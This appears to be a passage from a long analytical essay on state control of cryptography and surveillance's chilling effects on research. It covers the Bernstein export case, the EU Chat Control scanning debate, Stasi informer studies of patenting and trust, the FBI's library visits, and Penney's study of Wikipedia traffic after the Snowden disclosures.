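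In an earlier round, the NSA had approved the grant that later supported Rivest's work on RSA. According to the agency's internal history, the proposal was "so general that the Agency did not spot the threat", as Corrigan-Gibbs reports. A reviewer can judge only what a proposal contains, and a project's most important result may come from an idea the researcher has not had yet. Inman also obtained a promise that the Office of Naval Research would coordinate its grants with the NSA. The effect of that promise is hard to trace because funders often don't have to explain rejections.

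### Bernstein v. United States

Export law remained the strongest control. In 1978 Justice Department lawyers advised the White House that it was unconstitutional to make private researchers obtain a licence before disclosing cryptographic ideas, but the State Department kept its rules. In *RIP George Davida, veteran of the original crypto wars*, Patti (2026) writes that Davida defended the right to do research, Hellman the right to discuss it and Phil Zimmermann the right to distribute software. Zimmermann released a free encryption program, PGP, in 1991. It spread abroad over the internet, and prosecutors investigated him for three years before dropping the case.

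Daniel Bernstein went to court before publishing. As a graduate student at Berkeley, he devised an encryption method called Snuffle. The export rules restricted encryption but not hash functions, which reduce a message to a short fingerprint. Snuffle turned a hash function into a cipher, which showed how arbitrary that distinction was. Bernstein wanted to publish a paper about Snuffle with its human-readable source code, and to discuss both online. In 1992 he asked the State Department whether he needed a licence, and officials told him that Snuffle was a munition. The next year he asked about the paper, the code and the instructions separately, and they gave the same answer for each. After he sued in 1995, they said they had meant only the code.

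A federal appeals court ruled for Daniel Bernstein in May 1999, by two votes to one. The government had argued that source code is a tool because a computer can run it. Judge Betty Fletcher replied that cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to each other precisely, much as mathematicians use equations, and that it is still speech even if a machine can also use it. The dissenting judge considered it mainly a working device. Because Fletcher treated the code as speech, she held that requiring a licence to export it was a prior restraint, which needed strict safeguards, and that the rules had few. Officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export would conflict with national security or foreign policy, some applications had no final deadline, and applicants could not ask a court to review a refusal. The rules also allowed the export of the same code printed in a book.

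That ruling is no longer a precedent, because the appeals court withdrew it in September 1999 when it agreed to rehear the case before a larger panel. The government changed the rules in January 2000, and the larger panel sent the case back to the trial court without deciding it. The trial judge dismissed it in 2003, after the government said it would not enforce the remaining rules against Bernstein in the ways he feared. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a law professor's challenge to the same rules, another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code. *Junger* is therefore a better case to cite for that principle than Bernstein's.

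The new rules let companies sell strong encryption to most customers abroad after a single technical review. They also let anyone put publicly available source code online after emailing the government the code's web address. In 2021 the Commerce Department dropped the email requirement for most such code.

### Why control failed

Three employees of GCHQ, the NSA's British counterpart, worked out the main ideas of public-key cryptography between 1970 and 1974. The agency kept the work secret until 1997, but academics discovered the same ideas independently within a few years of GCHQ. Governments can't restrict the means of doing cryptography as they restrict uranium, because it requires only mathematics and a computer. Suppressing Diffie and Hellman's paper would probably have delayed the field by a few years at most.

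American law also did not bind foreign researchers and companies. In 1999 a survey by George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. The next year the US government chose a Belgian design as its new encryption standard.

Companies wanted strong encryption as soon as they began to do business online, and the export rules cost American firms sales. Web browsers for foreign customers typically had keys of only 40 bits. A key of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so an attacker had to try at most

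2⁴⁰ ≈ 1.1 trillion keys.

In 1997 a Berkeley student, Ian Goldberg, used about 250 computers to find a 40-bit key, the length that US rules generally allowed for export, in three and a half hours. Software firms lobbied Congress for years, and the White House announced the new export policy four months after Bernstein's court victory. The ruling added pressure, but the firms' lost business probably mattered more, since the government could have appealed further and kept its rules in the meantime.

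The government had more success controlling the use of cryptography than research into it. It could influence which ciphers businesses adopted, because businesses preferred ciphers in the national standards. In the 1970s the NSA pressed IBM to cut the key of the planned Data Encryption Standard from 64 bits to 48, and they settled on 56. Each bit removed halves the work of trying every key, so the compromise cut that work by a factor of 256. Inman denied in 1979 that the agency had weakened the standard, but declassified documents later showed that his denial was misleading at best. In 1998 a civil liberties group built a machine for under $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in less than three days. In 2015 researchers showed that attackers could still make many websites use the weak export keys.

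It is hard for outsiders to establish what US intelligence lost, because agencies do not disclose which messages they cannot read. Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs in 2014 that the loss was less than he had feared. Good systems became available, but few people outside governments wanted them, so foreign traffic stayed readable for longer than the NSA had expected. He had also changed his mind about the priority. After the theft of design data for the F-35 fighter, he said that he would now ask how soon researchers could provide encryption to protect companies as well as the government. His remark about weak demand was soon out of date, because in 2016 WhatsApp turned on end-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and the recipient read a message, for about a billion people. The police then lost access to much that they could once have obtained from the company with a warrant.

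### Scanning private messages in the European Union

The EU's proposed regulation on child sexual abuse, which critics call Chat Control, would leave cryptographers free to publish. The dispute is over whether companies may search people's messages, including encrypted ones. The European Commission's proposal of May 2022 would have let authorities order a company to scan its users' messages for abuse images and for grooming, in which an adult approaches a child online for sexual abuse. An order could last up to 24 months for images and 12 for grooming, according to Mondaq's *Chat Control*.

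A company that cannot read its users' messages could comply only by scanning on the device. Software on the phone would check each picture before encrypting it, or after decrypting it at the other end. To find known images, it would compute a perceptual hash, a fingerprint that changes little when someone crops or compresses the picture, and compare it with the fingerprints of images that analysts have confirmed as abuse. If two fingerprints were close enough, the software would report a match. A looser threshold catches more altered copies, but also more innocent pictures. New images and grooming have no confirmed fingerprint to match, so a classifier would have to detect them. The encryption would stay intact, but software that the user does not control would inspect the message.

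Child-protection groups point out that companies have scanned unencrypted services for more than a decade. ECLAG, a coalition of such groups, and DOT Europe, an association of internet companies, call these systems a basic layer of protection that preserves privacy (ECLAG and DOT Europe, 2026). Hannah Swirsky of the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes abuse images, told TechRadar's *Chat Control* that limiting searches to individual suspects would be a mistake given the scale of the problem. She has a point, and critics seldom answer it. Police often first identify a suspect through a match, so if they needed a suspect before searching, they would miss offenders whom nobody has reported.

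Cryptographers have opposed the plan in a series of open letters since July 2023. The latest, *Concerns of scientists and researchers Regarding the Proposed Detection Measures* (2026), had 594 signatories from 34 countries on December 1. The signatories write that offenders can easily evade perceptual hashes and that attackers can exploit them to make innocent people look guilty. They say nobody can build a reliable system for detecting new images and grooming with an error rate below a few percent. Even at 1%, a service that carried a billion harmless pictures a day would wrongly flag 10 million of them.

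German prosecutors already have trouble with false leads. In 2024 a specialist unit in North Rhine-Westphalia dropped about 2,300 cases because criminals had hijacked people's social media accounts to post abuse images. The software had recognised the images correctly, but the account holders were innocent. Vera Wilde reports this in Internet Policy Review's *Chat control proposes one law for two problems* and argues that the law should treat known and new images separately. She writes that engineers can test a matching program on known images, but nobody can establish a classifier's accuracy on images no one has seen. This goes too far, because engineers can count false alarms on ordinary family photographs and test a classifier on abuse images that police found after its training. They still cannot be sure how many future images it will miss, especially if offenders adapt.

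The letter's signatories also predict a chilling effect on private communication, particularly among teenagers, but cite no measurements of it. Software that looks for abuse images is unlikely to flag a scientist's draft. The larger risk for researchers is that whoever controls the list of fingerprints could add other material to it. The signatories give the example of a government searching for memes that criticize it. The danger is greatest on encrypted services, which now give people who discuss sensitive work the most protection.

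The Council, which represents the member states, dropped compulsory scanning from its position in November 2025. The temporary rules that allowed companies to scan voluntarily lapsed on April 3, 2026, after the European Parliament refused by one vote to extend them. In July the EU revived them until April 3, 2028, although no majority in the Parliament had voted in favour. Bluewin's *EU Reaches Consensus on "Chat Monitoring"* explains that the revived rules exclude end-to-end encrypted messages, which also rules out scanning on the device. Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and Yubo scan under these rules, and a person must confirm a suspected case before the company passes it to the authorities.

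In early December 2026 the permanent law was still under negotiation. The Council and the Commission wanted to make voluntary scanning permanent. The Parliament wanted to allow searches only of specific suspects, with a judge's approval, and only for known images. Negotiators had provisionally agreed to exclude encrypted messages, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026). But a document leaked on December 1 showed that Ireland, which chaired the Council's talks, had proposed deleting the voluntary scanning rules' explicit protection for encrypted messages. Reuter (2026) reports in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* that the German bar association warned this could let companies scan on the device. The negotiators planned to finish on December 8. If they failed, the temporary rules and their exemption for encrypted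 messages would stay in force until April 2028.

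## Informers and innovation in East Germany

East Germany provides measurements that are missing from the dispute over message scanning, because its secret police had far more informers in some counties than in others and many of its files survive. In 2015 three economists used these files to estimate how surveillance had affected later patenting. Their result comes closest to a causal estimate of how surveillance itself affects invention, but they left it out of later versions of their paper.

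### The informers

The German Democratic Republic founded its Ministry for State Security, or Stasi, in 1950. In the 1980s the Stasi had about 85,000 employees and 142,000 unofficial informers, who made up 0.84% of the population, according to *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2019). Informers kept their ordinary jobs and met secretly with a Stasi officer to report on friends, neighbours and colleagues. Officers chose whom to recruit and generally turned volunteers away. It is unclear how many informers had a choice. The 2019 paper calls compulsion very rare, but its 2016 version cites a 1967 survey in which 23% of informers said pressure had led to their recruitment.

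The Stasi preferred quiet methods to arrests. An informer's report could keep a student out of university or cost an employee a promotion or a job, and the family often suffered too. Steinert (2023) argues in *The Impact of Domestic Surveillance on Political Imprisonment* that surveillance made this possible, because a government that knows who its opponents are can jail fewer people and act covertly against the rest. The number of informers in a county therefore reflects both surveillance and punishments that left few public traces.

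The average county had 3.8 informers per 1,000 people, not counting those who helped with logistics rather than spying. The figure ranged from 1.2 to 10.3 across counties. Historians can only partly explain this variation. The Stasi paid attention to important industries and to places with a strong opposition, but the zeal of local officers probably mattered too. Each Stasi district office oversaw a group of counties and decided how to watch them, and differences between districts account for more than a quarter of the variation. The district of Magdeburg, for example, had 8% of the population but 17% of the phone conversations that the Stasi bugged.

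### Neighbours across a district border

Lichter and colleagues compared neighbouring counties on either side of a district border, because the Stasi may have placed its informers where people were already unusual, which would make a simple comparison of closely watched counties with others misleading. Neighbouring counties tend to have similar industries and histories. East Berlin set laws and economic policy for both sides, but the Stasi's strategy changed at the border. The government abolished the districts in 1990, so they could not treat the two sides differently after that. To follow people's later lives, the economists used a household survey that began interviewing East Germans in June 1990, and matched each person to the informer density of the county where they lived in 1989.

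One of two neighbours might still have more informers for a local reason, such as a troublesome parish. To deal with this, the economists used an instrument, a variable that shifts the suspected cause and has no other connection with the outcome. Theirs was the average informer density in all the *other* counties of the same district. It reflects how the district office liked to work and leaves out anything peculiar to the county itself. In simplified form, the calculation has two steps:

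predicted density = *a* × average density in the district's other counties + level of the pair

later outcome = *β* × predicted density + level of the pair

The level of the pair is what the two neighbouring counties have in common. Suppose district policy alone gave one county one more informer per 1,000 people than its neighbour, and residents of the county with more informers later earned 4% less than those next door. Then *β* is a 4% loss of earnings for each extra informer per 1,000 people.

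For *β* to be the effect of surveillance, the two counties must have been alike in everything else that matters, and people must not have moved to escape informers. Moving was hard, because the state allocated housing. Within the pairs, informer density was not significantly related to population, industry or the strength of the 1953 uprising, or to pre-war voting, religion and employment. But the pre-war test is rather imprecise, and it cannot rule out a difference in 1933 unemployment as large as the one the economists found after reunification.

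The estimates also depend on the districts having differed in nothing else. The instrument cannot rule out other differences between districts, because they would vary along with it. The economists reply that districts had no power to make laws. But they also suggest that some districts may have had many informers because their leaders were zealous and loyal, and zealous leaders may have ruined more careers too. Controlling for political arrests did not change the results, but that control misses quieter punishments. It is safest to read the estimates as the effect of the whole Stasi system, including its punishments.

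The table shows the estimated effects of having one standard deviation more informers, or about 1.4 more per 1,000 people. The estimates cover roughly the two decades after reunification.

| Outcome | Average | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Trusts strangers | 12% | −3 points |
| Votes or intends to vote | 79% | −4.5 points |
| Time spent unemployed | 10% | +1.4 points |
| Self-employed | 5% | −1.6 points |
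| Monthly income of those working | about €1,540 | −€84 |
| Years of education | 12.2 | −0.28 |

The effect on trust is small, at a tenth of a standard deviation, but the drop in self-employment is 1.6 percentage points, about a third of the average. The self-employment estimate is also the least certain, because it narrowly missed the usual thresholds for significance in stricter tests, which the economists ran because there were only 14 districts to compare. Political interest was already lower just after reunification, while the effects on income and unemployment became clear only in the mid-1990s.

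Across all counties, people in places with more informers trusted strangers slightly more, and the relation turned negative only within the border pairs. The economists suspect that the Stasi sent more informers to counties with a livelier civic life and better economic prospects. This is plausible, but it means that the effect on trust cannot be seen in the raw figures.

### What happened to the patents

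The first version, *The Economic Costs of Mass Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2015), included patents. The economists analysed these using a form of difference-in-differences rather than border pairs. They compared each county's patents per 100,000 people in 1929 with those in twelve years between 1993 and 2005, and tested whether patenting had developed worse in counties where the Stasi had more informers.

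Informer density had practically no estimated effect on patenting up to 1997. After that, counties with more informers fell behind. By 2005, one standard deviation more informers was associated with 2.4 fewer patents per 100,000 people, about a fifth of the average, with a confidence interval of roughly 0.2 to 4.6 fewer patents. Only the 2005 estimate is significant at the 5% level, though those for 2000 and 2003 meet a looser threshold. Every estimate from 1997 on is negative, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but the estimates are far from independent because they cover the same counties from year to year.

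The long gap between 1929 and 1993 is a greater weakness. In that time the counties went through a world war, Soviet occupation and four decades of central planning, any of which could have done more harm to the counties that were later closely watched. The economists could only compare 1928 with 1929 to check whether the counties were already diverging before the war.

The economists were cautious about this result because the decline began together with a wave of emigration to the West. Many of those who left were young and educated, so the counties may simply have had fewer inventors. Adjusting for population size did not change the result, but population size does not show who left. In 2015 the economists thought that spying had driven people away. In the 2019 version, they found no significant effect of spying on whether someone left their home county, which weakens this explanation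 too.

The patent result is missing from the abstract and introduction of the 2016 version. By 2019 the economists had dropped both the result and the method behind it. The 2019 paper defines all the variables it uses, and patents are not among them, but it does not discuss the change. The abstract of the 2021 journal article lists effects on income, unemployment and self-employment, as in 2019. Self-employment is the closest remaining measure to invention, but most people who open a business are not inventors. Dropping the patent result does not refute it, but an estimate that the economists no longer present is weak support for the claim that surveillance reduces invention. A better test seems possible, because patents could be studied with the border method that the 2019 paper applies to local wages and unemployment.

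### Other reasons for the East–West gap

East Germans still patent less than West Germans, but comparing the two regions cannot show how much of the gap is due to the Stasi, because all of East Germany had both the Stasi and central planning. Fritsch, Greve and Wyrwich (2025), in *The long-lasting impact of historical shocks on innovation activity*, describe the eastern innovation system as working poorly before the East adopted western institutions in 1990. Patenting then grew in both regions until recently, but it grew faster in the West, so the gap widened.

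The East fell behind especially in fields where both sides had specialised before reunification. That looks like the result of competition, because eastern laboratories in those fields suddenly faced stronger, established western rivals. Lingering fear of the Stasi should not depend on which fields western companies were good at. It could still have played some part, since the Stasi watched important industries closely and these may have been the fields the two countries shared. The East also lost many industrial laboratories when the state-owned firms were sold or closed in the early 1990s.

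Lichter and colleagues think the Stasi could explain up to half of the East–West income gap. They reach this figure by extrapolating their estimate to a county with no informers, though no such county existed. They call the calculation out-of-sample and offer no equivalent for patents.

The Stasi may have helped East German industry in one respect. Glitz and Meyersson, cited by D'Acunto, Schnorpfeil and Weber (2022) in *Big Brother Watches You (Even When He's Dead)*, found that the Stasi's industrial espionage in West Germany significantly narrowed the productivity gap between the two countries. The same ministry ran the informers who reported on their neighbours, but that was a different activity from spying on foreign companies.

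### Trust or conformity

Surveillance could reduce invention by destroying trust. Inventors have to show unfinished ideas to colleagues, suppliers and investors, any of whom could steal the ideas or, in East Germany, report the inventor. People who distrust their partners also spend time checking on them instead of developing new products. The 2019 paper tests part of this idea. When the economists controlled for trust and political engagement, the effect of surveillance on education almost vanished, but its effect on income shrank by only about a quarter. They call this evidence suggestive.

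D’Acunto and colleagues used the same household survey and a similar border comparison, but found no relation between informer density and trust, education or wealth. The results may differ because D’Acunto’s team looked only at heads of households and added the children of the original respondents. Until someone reconciles the two sets of results, the effect on trust remains uncertain.

They found conformity instead. Decades later, people from closely watched counties were less impulsive and inquisitive, more often held mainstream political views, and were more likely to keep their money in fixed-interest savings. They were also less likely to have emigrated from East Germany, the opposite of what the 2015 patent explanation requires. This fits Penney's theory that people who feel watched follow the social norm. Some of the measures are loose, since the paper also counts not being vegetarian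 as a sign of conformity, and with so many outcomes a few may be related to surveillance by chance. The decline in inquisitiveness matters most for research, but the 2019 paper found no effect on openness, a personality trait close to curiosity.

### Informers and machines

In 2016 Lichter and colleagues wrote that the effects seemed "independent of the surveillance technology". Three years later they thought that their findings on trust between people would probably be less relevant to electronic surveillance, though it could still damage trust in institutions. The later view is more convincing. Someone who learns that a colleague informed on her has reason to distrust colleagues. If a program scanned her email instead, she has reason to distrust the email company or the government. The difference is smaller when the program works through other people's accounts. If a colleague's software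 passes on every draft she receives, sending her a draft is risky even though she means no harm.

People may conform even if none of their friends is an informer, and a machine can make them feel as watched as a neighbour can, provided they know about it. East Germans knew about the informers, and one dissident compared the Stasi's presence to a scratching T-shirt. East Germany's hidden penalties are a closer parallel to machine surveillance. A student who was refused a university place often could not prove why, and a researcher who loses a grant or an account because of a classifier's secret score would be in much the same position.

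None of these studies examined scientists separately. The Stasi had special offices in seven major companies and universities, where one would look for an effect on research, but the economists only adjusted for the presence of these offices. Work on patents in China covers more modern technology, but it concerns internet filters, which block reading rather than monitor it. Machine surveillance may also be harder to study in this way. The Stasi could not place an informer in every office, so counties with few informers could serve as a comparison. A program that reads everyone's messages leaves no comparison group.

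## What people read after learning they are watched

When surveillance covers everyone, researchers can still compare what people read before and after they learn about it. They could do this after June 2013, when newspapers began to publish Edward Snowden's disclosures about the NSA. Traffic to Wikipedia articles on terrorism then dropped, as did some sensitive Google searches. Fear of the NSA probably explains only part of the drop on Wikipedia, and hardly any of this evidence concerns scientists. The FBI had asked about scientists' reading much more directly in the 1970s and 1980s, but nobody seems to have measured the effect.

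### The FBI in science libraries

FBI officials said the bureau's interest in library users began in 1962. Agents in its Library Awareness Program visited science and engineering libraries and asked staff to look out for "suspicious-looking persons" with a keen interest in subjects such as robotics or superconductivity, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Suit Seeks Data on Library User Probes by FBI*. Sometimes they asked which books or journals a person had borrowed. All of this literature was unclassified. In October 1987 the American Library Association warned its members that agents also wanted foreign students' names and the subjects they searched, as Henderson reported in *Washington Hotline*.

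The FBI could point to its 1986 arrest of Gennadiy Zakharov, a Soviet employee of the United Nations who had recruited a graduate student to collect technical material from university libraries. James Geer, who ran the bureau's intelligence division, told Congress that librarians might notice oddities, such as an agricultural attaché asking about a form of energy used in radar. Asking about such oddities was sensible, and it could expose a recruiter even if the literature itself was harmless. But librarians testified that agents had asked more generally about readers with foreign-sounding names, as College & Research Libraries News' *Washington Hotline* reported in 1988. Many students at a research university fit that description, and hardly any of them can have been spies.

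The FBI said it limited the program to the New York area, apart from visits elsewhere to follow up specific leads. Yet staff at 25 or more libraries across the country reported approaches. At the University of California, Los Angeles, two agents asked about a Russian student who had spent much of a month in the city photocopying, and encouraged an employee to stay alert. The library told them nothing, because it had a confidentiality policy and the employee did not recognise the student's photograph. Two organisations that sued the FBI for its files knew of no librarian who had cooperated, though any who had would have had little reason to say so.

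By 1988, laws in 38 states and the District of Columbia protected library records, so an agent there who asked for a borrower's records without a court order was asking the librarian to break the law. The Los Angeles Times news column *The Nation* (1988) reported that the FBI's director, William Sessions, promised that November that agents would stop asking for such records or for information about people with foreign-sounding names. The bureau would still contact libraries when it suspected espionage.

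The FBI also checked on its critics, running background checks on 266 people to find out whether a Soviet campaign was behind the protests, according to documents described in the Los Angeles Times article *FBI Checked on Critics of Its Library Probes*. A spokesman called the checks minimal. Even so, a foreign student who heard about them would have had good reason not to complain.

Forty-eight states now have laws protecting library records, and the other two, Kentucky and Hawaii, rely on official opinions, according to the American Library Association's *State Privacy Laws Regarding Library Records*. Hawaii's opinion, the Office of Information Practices' *OIP Op. Ltr. No. 90-30* (1990), protects borrowing records because they reveal people's "thoughts, associations, or beliefs". New York's law covers university libraries and protects database searches and questions to librarians, according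 to SALS's *Spotlight on Privacy and Confidentiality of Library Records*. Most of the laws let a library release records if the reader agrees or a court orders it.

These laws work best when the library holds the record, but scientists now do much of their reading on publishers' websites. A publisher's server receives the reader's internet address and a request for each page, and it can link both to a name if the reader has logged in. For example, the website of College & Research Libraries News displays how often people open each article. Its 1988 report on the FBI hearings had 20 views in December 2025. These totals don't identify anyone, but the logs behind them can include readers' addresses and names. If a page loads code from outside companies, they can also learn what someone is reading.

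A law about library records probably doesn't cover a log on a publisher's own server. AI reading tools add to the problem because they can record a reader's questions as well as the titles she opens. *New Report From EveryLibrary Institute* (Price, 2026) announced the institute's May 2026 analysis of how state laws apply to libraries' AI tools.

### Wikipedia after June 2013

Probably few readers knew about the FBI's visits before 1987, but the Snowden documents were front-page news around the world within days. The documents described PRISM, a program through which the NSA obtained data from internet companies. In *Chilling Effects*, Penney (2016) treated the news as a sudden shock and asked whether people then avoided articles that might make them look suspicious.

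Penney chose 48 English Wikipedia articles that matched terrorism keywords on a list the Department of Homeland Security uses to monitor social media. The topics include "dirty bomb", "car bomb" and "al-Qaeda", but also "Nigeria", "pirates" and "nationalism". Because readers might not have heard of the list, he checked that the topics were sensitive by having 415 people, recruited online, rate each one from 1 to 5. When he asked how likely they would be to avoid a topic if the government was monitoring people online, the average was 2.62, which is below the midpoint. Improvised explosive devices scored 3.46 and Nigeria 2.07.

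The 48 articles had 81 million views between January 2012 and August 2014. Their monthly average fell from 2.78 million before the disclosures to 2.25 million afterwards, or by 19%. An average cannot distinguish a sudden drop from a slow decline that was already under way, so Penney also used an interrupted time series. This method fits one straight line to the months before an event and another to the months after it:

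views in month *t* = *a* + *b* × *t* + *c* × after + *d* × months since the event

Here "after" is 0 before June 2013 and 1 from then on. The monthly trend before the event is *b*, the immediate jump or drop is *c*, and the trend afterwards is *b* + *d*.

For all 48 articles, *c* was a drop of 995,085 views, about a third of the total for May 2013. The trend did not change significantly. But the article on Hamas distorted these figures. People opened it 928,533 times in November 2012 and 1.22 million times in July 2014, when Israel and Hamas were at war, compared with about 72,000 times in a normal month. The second spike came near the end of the period, so it tilted the later line upwards and pushed its starting point down, which exaggerated the drop.

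Without the Hamas article, the immediate drop was 693,617 views, or 24%. The trend also reversed, from a gain of 41,421 views a month to a loss of 26,092. Leaving the article out is reasonable, since the spikes clearly came from the wars, but Penney's evidence for a lasting effect depends on leaving it out.

The table compares the terrorism articles with others. Its third row comes from subtracting the second from the first.

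| Articles | Drop in June 2013 | Monthly trend before | Monthly trend after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47 on terrorism, without Hamas | 24% | +41,400 | −26,100 |
| 30 of these, rated most sensitive | 26% | +26,100 | −12,000 |
| The other 17 | 23% | +15,300 | −14,100 |
| 23 on domestic security | 19% | +3,100 | −3,900 |
| 34 on infrastructure | 2% | −11,100 | −8,600 |
| All English Wikipedia | 15% | +114 million | +67 million |

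### Traffic, news and the choice of articles

Views of the whole English Wikipedia also fell by 15% in June 2013. Penney subtracts this from the drop in views of the terrorism articles and attributes the remaining drop, about 10 percentage points, to surveillance. The time of year may account for more of the drop than this allows. Many students stop reading for courses in June, and they may look up terrorism or nationalism for an essay more often than they look up a television series. Penney had only one earlier June to compare with, and his equation has no term for the season. But views of articles on infrastructure, such as "bridge" and "airport", barely fell, so the June dip did not affect every subject.

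The articles on domestic security are a closer comparison, because they cover agencies such as the CIA and the Coast Guard and probably attract similar readers. Penney reports that they showed no significant drop, and the estimate for all 25 articles is only about 3%. But when he left out the articles on the FBI and the United Nations, which had extreme months, the estimate rose to 19%, which is significant by the usual standard (*p* = 0.010 in his own results). It fell to 7% and was no longer significant after he corrected for the tendency of neighbouring months to resemble each other. The drop in the 30 most sensitive terrorism articles stayed at 25% after the same correction.

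That leaves a gap of 18 points between the two groups, but Penney did not test whether the gap itself could be due to chance. His standard errors allow a rough test. They amount to about 7 points for the terrorism articles and 10 for the security articles. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the gap is

√(7² + 10²) ≈ 12 points,

and the gap would have to reach about 24 points to pass the usual test. Eighteen points is suggestive, but one could not rule out chance on this evidence alone. The comparison is also imperfect in a way that could exaggerate the gap, because a spying scandal may send new readers to articles about the CIA and espionage.

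Views of the 30 articles that raters found most worrying fell by 26%, and views of the other 17 fell by 23%. The 17 are mostly on topics that few people would be nervous about reading, such as Nigeria, pirates and nationalism. They also include ammonium nitrate, a fertiliser that bomb-makers use, which Penney removed from the sensitive group because of one extreme month. If people were afraid, they should have avoided the most sensitive topics most, so the small difference suggests that something other than fear caused much of the sudden drop.

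News is a likely cause of high traffic before June. Two brothers bombed the Boston Marathon on April 15, 2013, seven weeks before the first Snowden stories, and people probably looked up terrorism, jihad and homemade bombs afterwards. Two days after the bombing, a fertiliser plant in Texas exploded, which may explain the extreme month for ammonium nitrate. Penney removed the spikes from the Gaza wars but kept April and May 2013. If the bombing raised traffic in those months, part of the June drop was a return to normal. It would also help explain the rising trend before June.

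The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017) praised Penney's careful methods, but pointed out that his view counts for the terrorism articles left out people reading on phones, while his total for the whole English Wikipedia included them. Because readers were moving from computers to phones, the continued growth in that total is a poor benchmark for the later decline in the terrorism articles.

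A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Phones accounted for 31.6% of English Wikipedia views in August 2014, according to The ed17 and Tony1 (2014), in *Wikipedia's traffic statistics understated by nearly one-third*. Earlier warnings in the Wikimedia Foundation's traffic reports had put the missing share at 15–20% on average across its language editions. Suppose the share was 20% in June 2013 and the total number of views stayed the same. Desktop views then fell by

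1 − 68.4 ÷ 80 ≈ 14.5%.

Over the same fourteen months, the fitted trend for the 17 less sensitive articles fell by about 13%, which the move to phones could fully explain. But the trend for the 30 sensitive articles fell by about 27%, roughly twice what phones would account for. This is better evidence for a chilling effect than the sudden drop in June, because here the more worrying topics did lose more readers. The news may still have played a part, since interest in al-Qaeda and homemade bombs would naturally fade in the months after the Boston bombing.

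Some people probably stopped opening these articles because of the disclosures, but Penney's figures do not establish how many. He acknowledges that he counted page views rather than people, that he could not see which countries the readers were in, and that they may have read the same material elsewhere. Someone who switched from Wikipedia to a news site, for example, would still have been reading about the topic.

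### Google searches

Penney adapted his design from *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (Marthews and Tucker, 2014), which studied 282 search terms in eleven countries. Marthews and Tucker took some terms from the same Homeland Security list and chose others because they were embarrassing rather than suspicious. Raters judged how likely each term was to cause trouble with the government and, separately, with a friend. Marthews and Tucker used these ratings to test whether people had become more guarded about everything or mainly about what might interest the authorities. They also used popular searches as a rough comparison group.

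Their data came from Google Trends, which publishes an index rather than search counts. The index divides the searches for a term by all searches in that place and period, then scales the result from 0 to 100. Suppose a term accounts for 1,000 of a million searches in one month and 1,100 of 1.2 million a year later. People searched for it 10% more often, but its share of all searches fell by about 8%, so the index fell too. The index therefore adjusts for the general growth in searching, which Penney had to handle separately, but it can also fall because people search more for other things.

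The estimated drop in searches depends on the version of the paper. Penney cites 5%, while another version gives roughly 10% for the terms most likely to bring trouble with the government. Neither figure justifies a claim that circulated online in 2014, that Americans had stopped searching for forbidden words. *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014), a post on the statistics blog StatsChat, called this a wild exaggeration of a small but definite change.

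According to the website Priceonomics, users abroad cut back on personally sensitive searches such as "escorts" or "gender reassignment", but Americans did not. This fits fear of the government better than a general loss of trust in Google, which should have reduced such searches in the United States too. StatsChat wrote that searches changed only in the United States, but this looks mistaken, because a later version of the paper refers to a longer-run effect on Google users in other countries.

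In Wittes's *Catherine Tucker on Google Trends and NSA Surveillance* (2014), Tucker wrote that there were many reasons to expect no effect, including that the disclosures might not interest most people. The small drop in searches is more believable because it was spread over many terms and countries, where a single news story matters less than in a set of 48 articles. But the disclosures reached all the countries at once, so none could serve as an unaffected comparison group. People who moved their sensitive searches to another search engine would also look the same as people who stopped making them.

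Other researchers found weaker or shorter reactions, as Penney reports. Sören Preibusch studied searches on Microsoft's Bing and the use of Tor, a browser that hides its user's identity. He found that people had begun to protect their privacy, but that the change faded quickly. His data ended in January 2014. His finding is consistent with the other two studies, since people can lose interest in privacy software and still avoid certain searches. In a laboratory experiment, Yoan Hermstrüwer and Stephan Dickert found little sign that the risk of embarrassing publicity made people behave more cautiously. They warned that participants who chose publicity may already have been more inclined to conform.

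Penney followed Wikipedia's traffic for longer than Preibusch followed Bing's, but only until August 2014. If fear was the cause, fourteen months is long enough to show that it lasted more than a few weeks, but too short to support his suggestion that the effect may be permanent.

### Interviews with people who feel watched

More recent evidence comes mostly from interviews. For a United Nations study published in 2026, the special rapporteur Gina Romero and the academics Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray collected testimony from 152 activists, human rights defenders and journalists in 84 states. All had been targets of digital surveillance, according to Computer Weekly's *Chilling effects of surveillance threaten democracy, UN finds*. Some censored themselves, avoided certain people or meetings, or stopped using social media or the internet. Others carried on but switched to encrypted messages,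 worked less visibly or softened their language. Romero and her colleagues concluded that people react in these ways whether surveillance is real or only suspected.

These accounts explain reactions that don't appear in traffic figures. A journalist who reads through a private connection has not given up her work, although Wikipedia's page counts would show no difference. The softer language fits Penney's later theory of conformity.

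But interviews with people already targeted cannot show how common a chilling effect is. Romero's team had no comparison group of similar activists who had not been watched, and interviewed an average of fewer than two people per state. Many activists like those interviewed also face harassment or arrest, so their caution may be a response to punishment as much as to surveillance. The interviews may also understate the harm, since people who have withdrawn from public life are harder to find and less willing to talk.

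Kaleva, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI*, interviewed 18 Americans who had asked chatbots about sexual and reproductive health, half of them from states that ban abortion. Participants thought chatbots were riskier for their privacy than search engines, and some feared government surveillance. Most still shared intimate details because the answers were useful, and few did more to protect themselves than leave details out or delete them. However, they were much more worried about asking about abortion than about other topics.

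The study could not include anyone too frightened to ask a chatbot about these subjects, so it probably overstates how willing people are to ask. It does suggest that the topic affects their willingness more than general concern about privacy does, since people will tell a company a good deal about themselves unless they think a prosecutor might read it.

### Scientists as readers

None of these researchers measured scientists separately, and neither Wikipedia's public counts nor Google's index shows what users do for a living. A physicist who works on uranium enrichment has little use for Wikipedia's article on it, and her research would not slow if some casual readers avoided that article. Students and scientists entering a new field depend more on general sources, so they are the most likely to lose something.

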